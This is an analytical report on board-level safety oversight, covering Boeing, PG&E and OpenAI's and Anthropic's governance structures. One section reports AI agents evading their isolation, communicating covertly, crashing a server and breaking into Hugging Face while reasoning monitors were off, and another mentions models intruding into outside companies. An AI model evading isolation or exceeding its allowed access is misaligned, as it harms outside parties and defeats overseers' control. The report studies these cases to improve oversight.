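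Blue Bell's directors made two arguments that a board in any industry might make. They pointed out that the company followed food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that, to the court, this did not mean the board itself was monitoring food safety. The directors also pointed out that managers regularly briefed them on operations. But the managers decided whether to cover food safety in those briefings, and according to JD Supra, the court held that leaving this to their discretion isn't enough when the risk is "essential and mission critical".

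Directors can face liability if they never tried to set up a system for reporting a critical risk, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignored a serious warning, which lawyers call a red flag. *Marchand* requires directors to make an honest effort to ensure that bad news about the most important dangers reaches them, even when managers would prefer not to send it. It doesn't require a company to appoint a safety director or to have few accidents.

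### Boeing's board before the crashes

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for breaching this duty. In 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn let the claim proceed on both grounds in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. A judge at that stage assumes that the shareholders' detailed allegations are true, and no court ever tried the facts.

Shareholders alleged that none of the charters of Boeing's five board committees mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on money and production. In August 2011 the directors approved the 737 MAX, and three people present said no director asked what larger engines would mean for safety. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board was staffed by middle managers and had no means of reporting to the directors. In 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the programme that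 "all my internal warning bells are going off". Neither his warning nor similar ones from other employees reached the board.

The first crash was on October 29, 2018. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about it a week later, in a half-page email. He told them the fleet was safe and didn't mention MCAS, the software behind the crash.

The board formed an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash and two months after *Marchand*. In November 2021 the directors settled the lawsuit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The terms also bound the company to several reforms:

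- an independent board committee on aerospace safety, with regular reports from management
- at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight
- an internal product safety organisation reporting to both the chief engineer and the committee
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board.

Boeing also set up an ombudsperson programme through which employees, including those who approved designs on the government's behalf, could raise concerns confidentially. The expertise requirement for directors was looser than the one the CSB had proposed for BP, because a former airline executive could meet it through aviation experience without ever having worked in safety.

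### The door plug

By 2022 Boeing's board was much better placed to oversee safety. Its safety committee consisted of independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, manufacturing and aviation. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely with eight people slightly hurt. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers removed four bolts and opened the plug, then closed it without putting the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, so nothing prompted an inspection, and nobody working that day had experience with door plugs.

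Managers had told the directors about many of the underlying problems, including inexperienced workers, Spirit's defects, repairs done out of sequence and employees who wrongly certified that a manufacturing step was complete. In 2023 the directors heard that Boeing's efforts to fix the certification problem had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Shareholders sued again, arguing that the board had received dozens of red flags but kept production targets that the factories couldn't safely meet.

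The same judge dismissed the case in August 2026. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, held that these reports were at most "yellow flags" about general risks that managers were already working on. She agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Had she ruled otherwise, directors would have had a reason to ask for fewer reports. But the ruling also means that a board with a busy safety committee and good minutes has little to fear from this kind of lawsuit, even if the reports describe the same unsolved problem year after year. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend keeping detailed records of how a board followed up on risks, partly because these help to defend it. (Their firm represented Boeing and its directors.)

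Part of the ruling shows how a board can receive a warning without learning much from it. The shareholders claimed that directors should have known that workers were failing to record when they removed parts, the failure that led to the missing bolts. Annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and other formal notices from the FAA, but Zurn noted that the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what those notices were about. A safety director could have asked to read the letters and notices.

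The door plug accident shows that an active committee with relevant experience isn't enough to prevent a serious failure on the factory floor. Nobody knows what would have gone wrong without the committee, so the accident doesn't prove it was useless. It responded faster than the old board had, meeting within a day of the accident, and some of its members inspected the factory within two weeks.

### PG&E and the price of a certificate

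PG&E supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. Its board had assigned safety to a committee years before November 2018, when a worn hook on a high-voltage line broke and started the Camp Fire. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later and eventually pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

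California responded by making board reform a condition of financial protection. Under Assembly Bill 1054, enacted in July 2019, an electric utility can apply each year for a safety certificate. To qualify, it must, among other things, have a board safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience, and it must report to the state regulator on safety at board level. If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, the regulator presumes the company acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. The law also limits how much the company must repay to a state fund for wildfire victims' claims.

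In May 2020, the California Public Utilities Commission approved PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy on the condition that the company accept an independent safety monitor and a six-step process of increasingly strict supervision. At the last step, PG&E could lose its licence to operate. This gives the regulator much more power than a recommendation or a lawsuit would, because a utility that neglects its safety committee could lose protection worth billions of dollars before any accident happens.

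The fires continued for a time. In September 2020 a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In April 2021 the commission put PG&E on the first step of closer supervision because the company had not focused its tree-clearing on the most dangerous lines. That July another tree hit a line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres.

PG&E's record has improved since then. In 2021 it began setting lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault, such as a branch touching a wire. The company reported 68% fewer fires starting on those lines in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020, and no major fires from its equipment in 2023 or 2024. The settings also cause sudden blackouts for customers. It is unclear how much the directors contributed to the improvement. Wetter weather in some of those years helped, and PG&E already had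 strong reasons to change after a criminal conviction and a bankruptcy.

### Evidence across companies

A company usually reforms its board when its safety record is at its worst, and a record that bad often improves even without reform. Before-and-after comparisons at BP or PG&E therefore tend to make the reforms look more effective than they were. A better test would compare many companies with and without expert directors, but the statistical evidence is thin and mostly indirect. The studies of bank risk committees found no clear fall in risk after the law required banks to create them.

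Research on American mines gives a more encouraging result. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mine owners that file reports with the securities regulator include their safety violations in those reports, although the information was already public elsewhere. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with others. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines whose owners had to report, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. Putting safety figures in a document that directors and investors already read seems to have changed how managers ran the mines. But the study tested the effect of attention and publicity, not of expert directors, and it measured ordinary injuries and violations rather than disasters.

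The effect of safety directors on disasters is hard to measure because disasters are rare. Suppose one company in 200 has a disaster in a given year. Over ten years, 100 companies with safety directors would be expected to have five disasters if the directors made no difference, and two or three if they halved the risk. That difference could easily be due to luck. Researchers can count smaller events instead, but BP mistakenly used minor injury figures to judge the chance of an explosion at Texas City.

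### What directors get to see

In November 2010, methane exploded in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine and killed 29 men. The company's board had a health and safety committee whose charter required it to meet every six months, but it had not met for 13 months. The directors never learned that an insurance survey had warned of a methane explosion, and they relied on managers' assurances that the gas was "more a nuisance" than a serious problem. None of the six directors had experience of underground coal mining, and the board had only recently started looking for someone who did.

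Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, had a board committee for health, safety and the environment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that it met once in 2010, the year of the disaster, while the audit committee met 17 times. Transocean then paid bonuses for what it called its best year ever in safety. The bonus formula counted injuries and dropped objects but had no measure for well explosions.

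An expert might have noticed that the formula left out the worst danger. Recognising what is missing from a report is probably the most valuable thing a safety director does, and it is hard for anyone who has never worked in the field. But expertise doesn't help with a document the director has no reason to suspect exists, such as the Pike River survey. To learn about such documents, the board needs sources of information that managers don't filter.

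The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* suggests that offshore oil companies have at least one director with relevant education and experience. The board should also name a process safety champion, who raises the subject at every meeting, visits sites routinely and receives news of incidents as they happen. The guidance is voluntary. The CSB had wanted the federal offshore regulator to issue it, but the regulator declined, saying it lacked the authority.

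Site visits help only if directors can choose where to go and whom to talk to, because managers can easily prepare a factory for visitors. A board could also let its safety committee hire its own advisers and request any safety document without going through the chief executive. Boeing's product safety organisation reports to its board's safety committee as well as to the chief engineer, so the directors can question its staff directly. Directors with this much access might try to run the company, and managers may object for that reason. A rule that directors may read anything but give orders only through the chief executive would remove most of this risk.

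One safety director can't be an expert in every danger. In the imagined dispute over a biological-weapons filter, a director who had run a biology laboratory would know to ask for the testers' transcripts instead of a summary, but might be no better than the other directors at judging whether thieves could steal the model. The other directors may also stop asking questions about safety once a specialist joins the board, as some banks' managers may have become less careful after their bank appointed a chief risk officer. A board could reduce these risks by choosing two safety directors from different fields and asking every director to record a view before a major release.

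## Board safety oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic give people outside management more of a formal say over safety than other leading AI companies do. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can stop a release, and Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors.

### November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still had full legal control of the business. On November 17 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reinstated him within days. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

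OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. But an AI company is worth little without its researchers, and these researchers could work elsewhere. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a high price. The directors had explained the dismissal only in a short, vague statement, so employees had little reason to support them.

A board takes a much smaller risk by delaying a release than by dismissing a chief executive. Employees may resent waiting a month, but they are unlikely to resign over it. A narrow power over releases may therefore be easier to use than the power of dismissal.

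### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit do charitable work and no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, objected. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. California's investigation lasted a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

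In October 2025 both states allowed OpenAI to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return they obtained 20 concessions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the ones that matter most for safety:

- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
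- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's own directors must have no seat on the company's board.

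Because the committee can go beyond the thresholds, it can act on a danger that no test covers, even if an executive points out that the model passed the existing tests.

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI can no longer withdraw those powers without risking legal action by two states.

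*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes gaps in the agreements. It comes from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan. The full extent of the committee's powers apparently depends on a document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the reorganisation, so removing a director it wanted to keep would take about 90% of the other votes. That seems a fairly strong defence, though it weakens as OpenAI sells more shares.

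The coalition also worries about a warrant that gives the nonprofit extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Over that period, a delay of a few weeks would hardly affect the chance of reaching the target, but a two-year pause might.

### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered a similar question in May 2026, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman: "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said that on many other occasions the committee had held up a model by requesting more information before its final review, and that he had met no resistance.

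This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. Kolter didn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. OpenAI could answer many of these questions by publishing, a few months after each delayed release, the date and length of the delay and a general reason for it. The committee is the public's main safeguard, and people shouldn't have to rely on a lawsuit to learn that it has been used.

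### The Hugging Face attack as a test of oversight

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 developed over two months, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it. Not For Private Gain put together the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

- **May 12:** AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep isolated from one another began communicating on an improvised message board. One team noticed that month but did not understand its significance.
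- **June 27:** Staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on July 7.
- **Later in July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and took more than 17,000 separate actions there over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

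OpenAI has acknowledged that the automated monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what part the committee played. The company may have failed to tell the committee's members about the message board or the June warning, or the members may have known and shown poor judgment in letting the tests continue. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, so the committee may be supervising an inquiry into what its own members knew. Japan's nuclear regulator avoided this problem at TEPCO by having the company form a new committee. METR's outside investigation covered the agents' behavior but not that of OpenAI's directors.

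The agents also carried out the attack before any release, while OpenAI was still training and testing them. The committee may review how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but its best-known power is to stop a launch. If it concentrates on launch decisions, it will see such a model too late. It would help if staff had to tell the chair within 24 hours whenever an agent escapes its test environment, and needed the committee's consent to restart the test.

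OpenAI's written procedures were also out of date. In early September 2026 its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for catastrophic risk, still dated from April 2025. It described the company as it was before the reorganisation and did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. The framework also said OpenAI would update it before any model reached a critical level of danger, but OpenAI had not done so when it decided that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities. On August 18 the company promised new safeguards and a revised framework, and said it was slowing some training in the meantime.

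### Staff, overlapping boards and a new director

The committee's members work part-time. The agreements oblige the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that anyone's job is to help the committee. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

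Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is "a grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer is partly reasonable, because a nonprofit can oversee a laboratory without having its own. But someone has to read the test results for the committee, and company employees who do this work for the people under review. Two or three analysts whom only the committee could hire and dismiss would avoid that conflict and cost very little by OpenAI's standards.

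The two boards also share most of their members, so if the nonprofit used its power to dismiss the company's directors, its own directors would largely be dismissing themselves. In September, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by the coalition's count. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. Customers want reliable models and may judge them strictly, but they are also likely to want them soon.

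On September 9, 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the committee. He had led OpenAI's early work on aligning language models and later served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put his subjective probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thinks AI agents trained to earn as much reward as possible may learn to undermine human control, and that AI may soon automate AI research and make the problem much worse.

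He wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He did not want his appointment to count as an endorsement, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

Christiano has no seat on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline. The critical *OpenAI Report Card*, which reviews the first year of the agreements, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing does suggest outside pressure, but Christiano is still useful because he can examine a technical argument without relying on a summary, which few directors of any company can do. However, nine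 of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

The agreements also require the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around late October 2026 and had not appeared by early September. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, what resources the committee has, and when the committee learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also asked whether the committee's rights would continue if OpenAI sells shares to the public, as it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

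### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Two executives make Anthropic's main safety decision. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They share the report, their decision and the internal criticism with the board and the trustees afterwards.

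The officer also reviews major contracts, checks whether the policy gets enough resources and decides what its unclear passages mean. The policy sets no term for the post, no grounds for removal and no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, were both cofounders. A cofounder is hard to intimidate or dismiss but, unlike a safety head paid in cash, has a great deal of money tied to the share price. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At that price, each stake is worth about $20 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $2 billion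 on paper, or about $400 million after subtracting the 80% that each cofounder has pledged to give away.

The board and the trustees have to approve a risk report themselves only when it relies on the argument about competitors' models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI on an earlier version of the policy, describes approval as necessary when a decision is "partly" based on that argument. Version 3.4 requires only extra analysis for partial reliance, and approval when the argument plays "a major role". The two executives would presumably judge whether it does, though the trustees will see the report and could object.

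The policy also requires Anthropic to give at least 200 employees an unredacted copy of each report, which makes it harder to hide a problem from the staff. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

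### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) owns a single special share in Anthropic that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic, and the company pays trustees only for their time (Anthropic, in its announcement of a new trustee).

Since April 2026 the trustees have had the more direct power to call for an outside review of a risk report, in public or in private. Anthropic must get their approval of the reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships there. The reviewers see almost everything and can publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. By contrast, OpenAI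 itself approves the assessors it lets onto its premises.

Unless its trustees request one, Anthropic must hold a full outside review only when a report covers a model above a very high threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The threshold is met when Anthropic's models can fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. Otherwise, an outside review happens only if the trustees ask for one or Anthropic volunteers.

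Critics of the trust doubt its power and its expertise. Anthropic's founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even without a vote, OpenAI's employees defeated the board in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on certain matters, and many own shares that gain value when the company grows fast. But the founders apparently can't overrule the trustees without the employees' support.

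The trust has also left seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. The other three directors could have tied a vote, and the chief executive had the power to break the tie. The trust could have prevented this by filling its fourth seat. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly how others could change or end it.

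Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano and Jason Matheny, the two early trustees with the most experience of AI risk, both left. Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026, by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke has extensive experience of making unpopular decisions under pressure, and Stubbs advises the US government on national security science. But none of the four has made a career of testing AI models, so they would depend heavily on the outside reviewers.

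Defenders reply that the trust is a backstop meant to keep the company from drifting towards profit over many years, and that choosing directors calls for judgment more than technical skill. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers describe a failsafe that lets large majorities of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Their motive was reasonable, since nobody had tried this structure before and a trust that made serious mistakes could otherwise keep making them forever. But the failsafe is also the most obvious way for investors or founders to get rid of an inconvenient trust.

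Anthropic's directors have less legal protection than OpenAI's for choosing safety over profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose. A director could use that rule to defend a vote for either an expensive delay or a launch. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this sort of latitude "wiggle room". Anthropic also listed on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to have internal auditors.

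### The parts of independence compared

| Part | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Nonprofit's board | Not specified in the policy | Existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| Removal | Nonprofit's board | No protection in the policy | One-year terms, renewed by fellow trustees |
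| Money | Company must supply resources, but the amount is secret | Officer oversees resources for the policy | Trustees have no shares |
| Information | Chair receives what the company's directors regularly get | Draft reports and internal criticism | Finished risk reports and regular briefings |
| Decision rights | Can halt a release | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Elects most directors, approves some risk reports |
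| Outside backing | Two attorneys general | Yearly outside check of procedure | Can call in outside reviewers |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest power and outside backing, but its independence is doubtful because of its shared directors and lack of staff. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business but further from its decisions. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

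In the imagined dispute over a biological-weapons filter ten days before launch, OpenAI's committee could stop the release that week if somebody told it about the failed test. Anthropic's trustees could call for an outside review, but the reviewers would have 30 days to comment, and electing new directors would probably take even longer. The trustees could also call the directors, who, like any board, can order the chief executive to wait. Anthropic's design is better suited to correcting a company that gradually becomes careless than to stopping a bad decision within days.

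Each company could adopt the stronger part of the other's design. OpenAI could fill more of the nonprofit's board seats with people who neither sit on the company's board nor do business with the company. Anthropic could let the trustees pause a release for two weeks while the board considers it. Anthropic could also send the trustees the risk assessment before the two executives decide, since it is much easier to influence a decision than to reverse one.

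### Other developers and a compulsory committee

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and no outside trust or nonprofit can overrule Alphabet's directors. DeepMind asked for a more independent legal structure for years, but Google refused, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Meta's board has a general oversight role, and xAI's framework describes no oversight body. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their structure. The delays that OpenAI's committee obtained are weak evidence against such a broad conclusion, because a company can accept a short delay without giving up much profit.

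The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen have proposed requiring AI companies' boards to have a safety committee, which would cover companies that have never set one up voluntarily. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because there was a charity to protect, but they have no such leverage over Meta or Alphabet.

Experience in other industries suggests that a law would achieve little if it only required companies to have a board safety committee. Researchers found no evidence that American banks became safer when the law required them to create risk committees, and Boeing's safety committee met often but did not prevent the door plug accident. OpenAI's committee already has unusually strong powers, but it isn't clear that anyone told its members what the agents were doing. A law would do more if it also gave the committee its own staff, a majority of members with no other tie to the company,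 prompt notice of serious incidents and authority over models still in testing. It should probably apply only to the few companies that build the most capable models, because a start-up with 12 employees would struggle to find enough independent directors.

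## Can internal independence hold without an outside regulator?

OpenAI can't quietly weaken its board's safety committee, because two state attorneys general could take it to court. Few other protections for safety staff at AI companies have an outsider behind them, and a sceptic can argue that they therefore won't last:

1. A company that grants a protection can take it back, and the executives it restrains usually have a say in the decision.
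2. Competition rewards the company that takes it back first.
3. So the protection lasts only if someone outside the company can punish its removal.

### Taking back a promise

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the two people the policy restrains most, propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trustees.

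Some of the revisions added protection, such as the trustees' power to call for outside reviews, while others reduced it. Until July 2026, every employee with regular clearance was entitled to an unredacted copy of each risk report. Anthropic then reduced the requirement to at least 200 people because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It reasoned that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

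A safety head's fixed term costs much less than a pause, so a company has less reason to break that promise, at least until the safety head uses the post to block a release. Suppose two rivals each have a safety head with that power, and it costs each company $200 million in delays. A company that abolishes the power avoids the delays and takes $500 million of business from its rival. Each abolition also adds $200 million to both companies' expected losses from accidents. With these invented figures, a company's results would be:

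| | Rival keeps the power | Rival abolishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the power | −$200 million | −$900 million |
| Company abolishes it | +$300 million | −$400 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $500 million better off abolishing the power. But if both companies abolish it, each loses $400 million, compared with $200 million if both keep it. A penalty would have to exceed $500 million to change the decision, or $2 billion if regulators caught only one violation in four. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

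Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes keep an agreement without a regulator, each complying as long as the other does. Anthropic's policy makes a similar conditional promise. If the company has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its most capable models until their safeguards match those competitors'. An agreement to keep internal oversight independent would be harder to maintain, because a company can't easily see whether a rival's head of safety still has any power.

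Competition doesn't always reward companies for dropping safeguards. Many large banks set up risk committees before the law required them, presumably because they found the committees useful. The sceptic's argument about competition is most convincing where a safeguard mainly protects people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

### Who else could punish a company

Charters and trusts partly address the first step, because someone other than management must agree to a change. But someone must also have the right to enforce them. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so only shareholders who own at least 2% of its stock, or at least $2 million worth if it is listed, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. People whom a model might harm cannot bring such a suit.

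A contract could give an outsider the right to enforce a safety office's independence. For example, an AI company could agree to pay a nonprofit $500 million if it dismissed its safety head without a board vote. But the company and the nonprofit could agree to cancel the contract at any time, and American courts often refuse to enforce a payment meant as a punishment. A lender could demand early repayment if the company closed its safety office, but lenders can waive their conditions, and they may want the next product released on time.

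Insurers have served as an outside check in nuclear power, where the plant owners' mutual insurer bases premiums partly on safety ratings. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers can't yet do the same for AI because they have no trusted outside assessment. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Even with good assessments, an insurer that covers the first $1 billion of losses has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

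Courts can use consumer protection and securities law to punish a company that lies about its safety office, but they are much less likely to punish one that announces it is closing the office.

Employees can quit, but the people most likely to resign over safety are also the ones most likely to object if they stay. Jan Leike's public resignation in 2024 did not stop OpenAI from disbanding his team. The threat to quit will also weaken if AI does more of the research.

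All these outsiders need to know what happened. Freedman and Hadfield write that the public learned of the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, reports that Hugging Face published its own account five days before OpenAI did. The claim fits Anthropic's case better. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and nobody detected the break-ins until Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement.

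### The chemical industry's promises

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical makers responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and accidents that their trade association required members to adopt. Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous, a description that fits AI.

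King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry self-regulation without sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that thousands of plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The association had no effective way to punish members who ignored the codes, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the programme's good reputation without following them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the general difficulty that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to police itself.

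The comparison has a weakness, since companies with a poor record may find it harder to improve for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of joining from the effect of what kind of company joins. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they found that members' plants emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds.

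This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution drifts over its neighbours. By the same reasoning, an AI company without a regulator might do well at preventing theft of its models, but worse at preventing misuse that mostly hurts strangers.

Terry Yosie, a representative of the industry's trade association, told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had since replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. The early results therefore count against codes without checks, but they don't show that every industry scheme must fail.

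### When companies keep their word

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies keep their promises to police themselves. Their sample was American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites could make such a promise by reporting their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, which reduced their penalties in return.

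Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

The finding about threats complicates the sceptic's third step. Inspection seems to help, but a company that makes a promise to escape a penalty may do only the minimum to keep it. Such companies may also have been worse to begin with. OpenAI made its promises about its safety committee while two attorneys general were deciding whether to oppose its reorganisation, so this evidence suggests checking more often whether the company keeps them.

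### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades stay confidential, but chief executives learn them at a meeting in front of their peers.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), named for the operators' belief that an accident at one plant could shut them all down. He found that peer pressure worked on most companies. For the rest, the federal regulator, the NRC, mattered as the "gorilla in the closet" that INPO could point to when a company ignored INPO.

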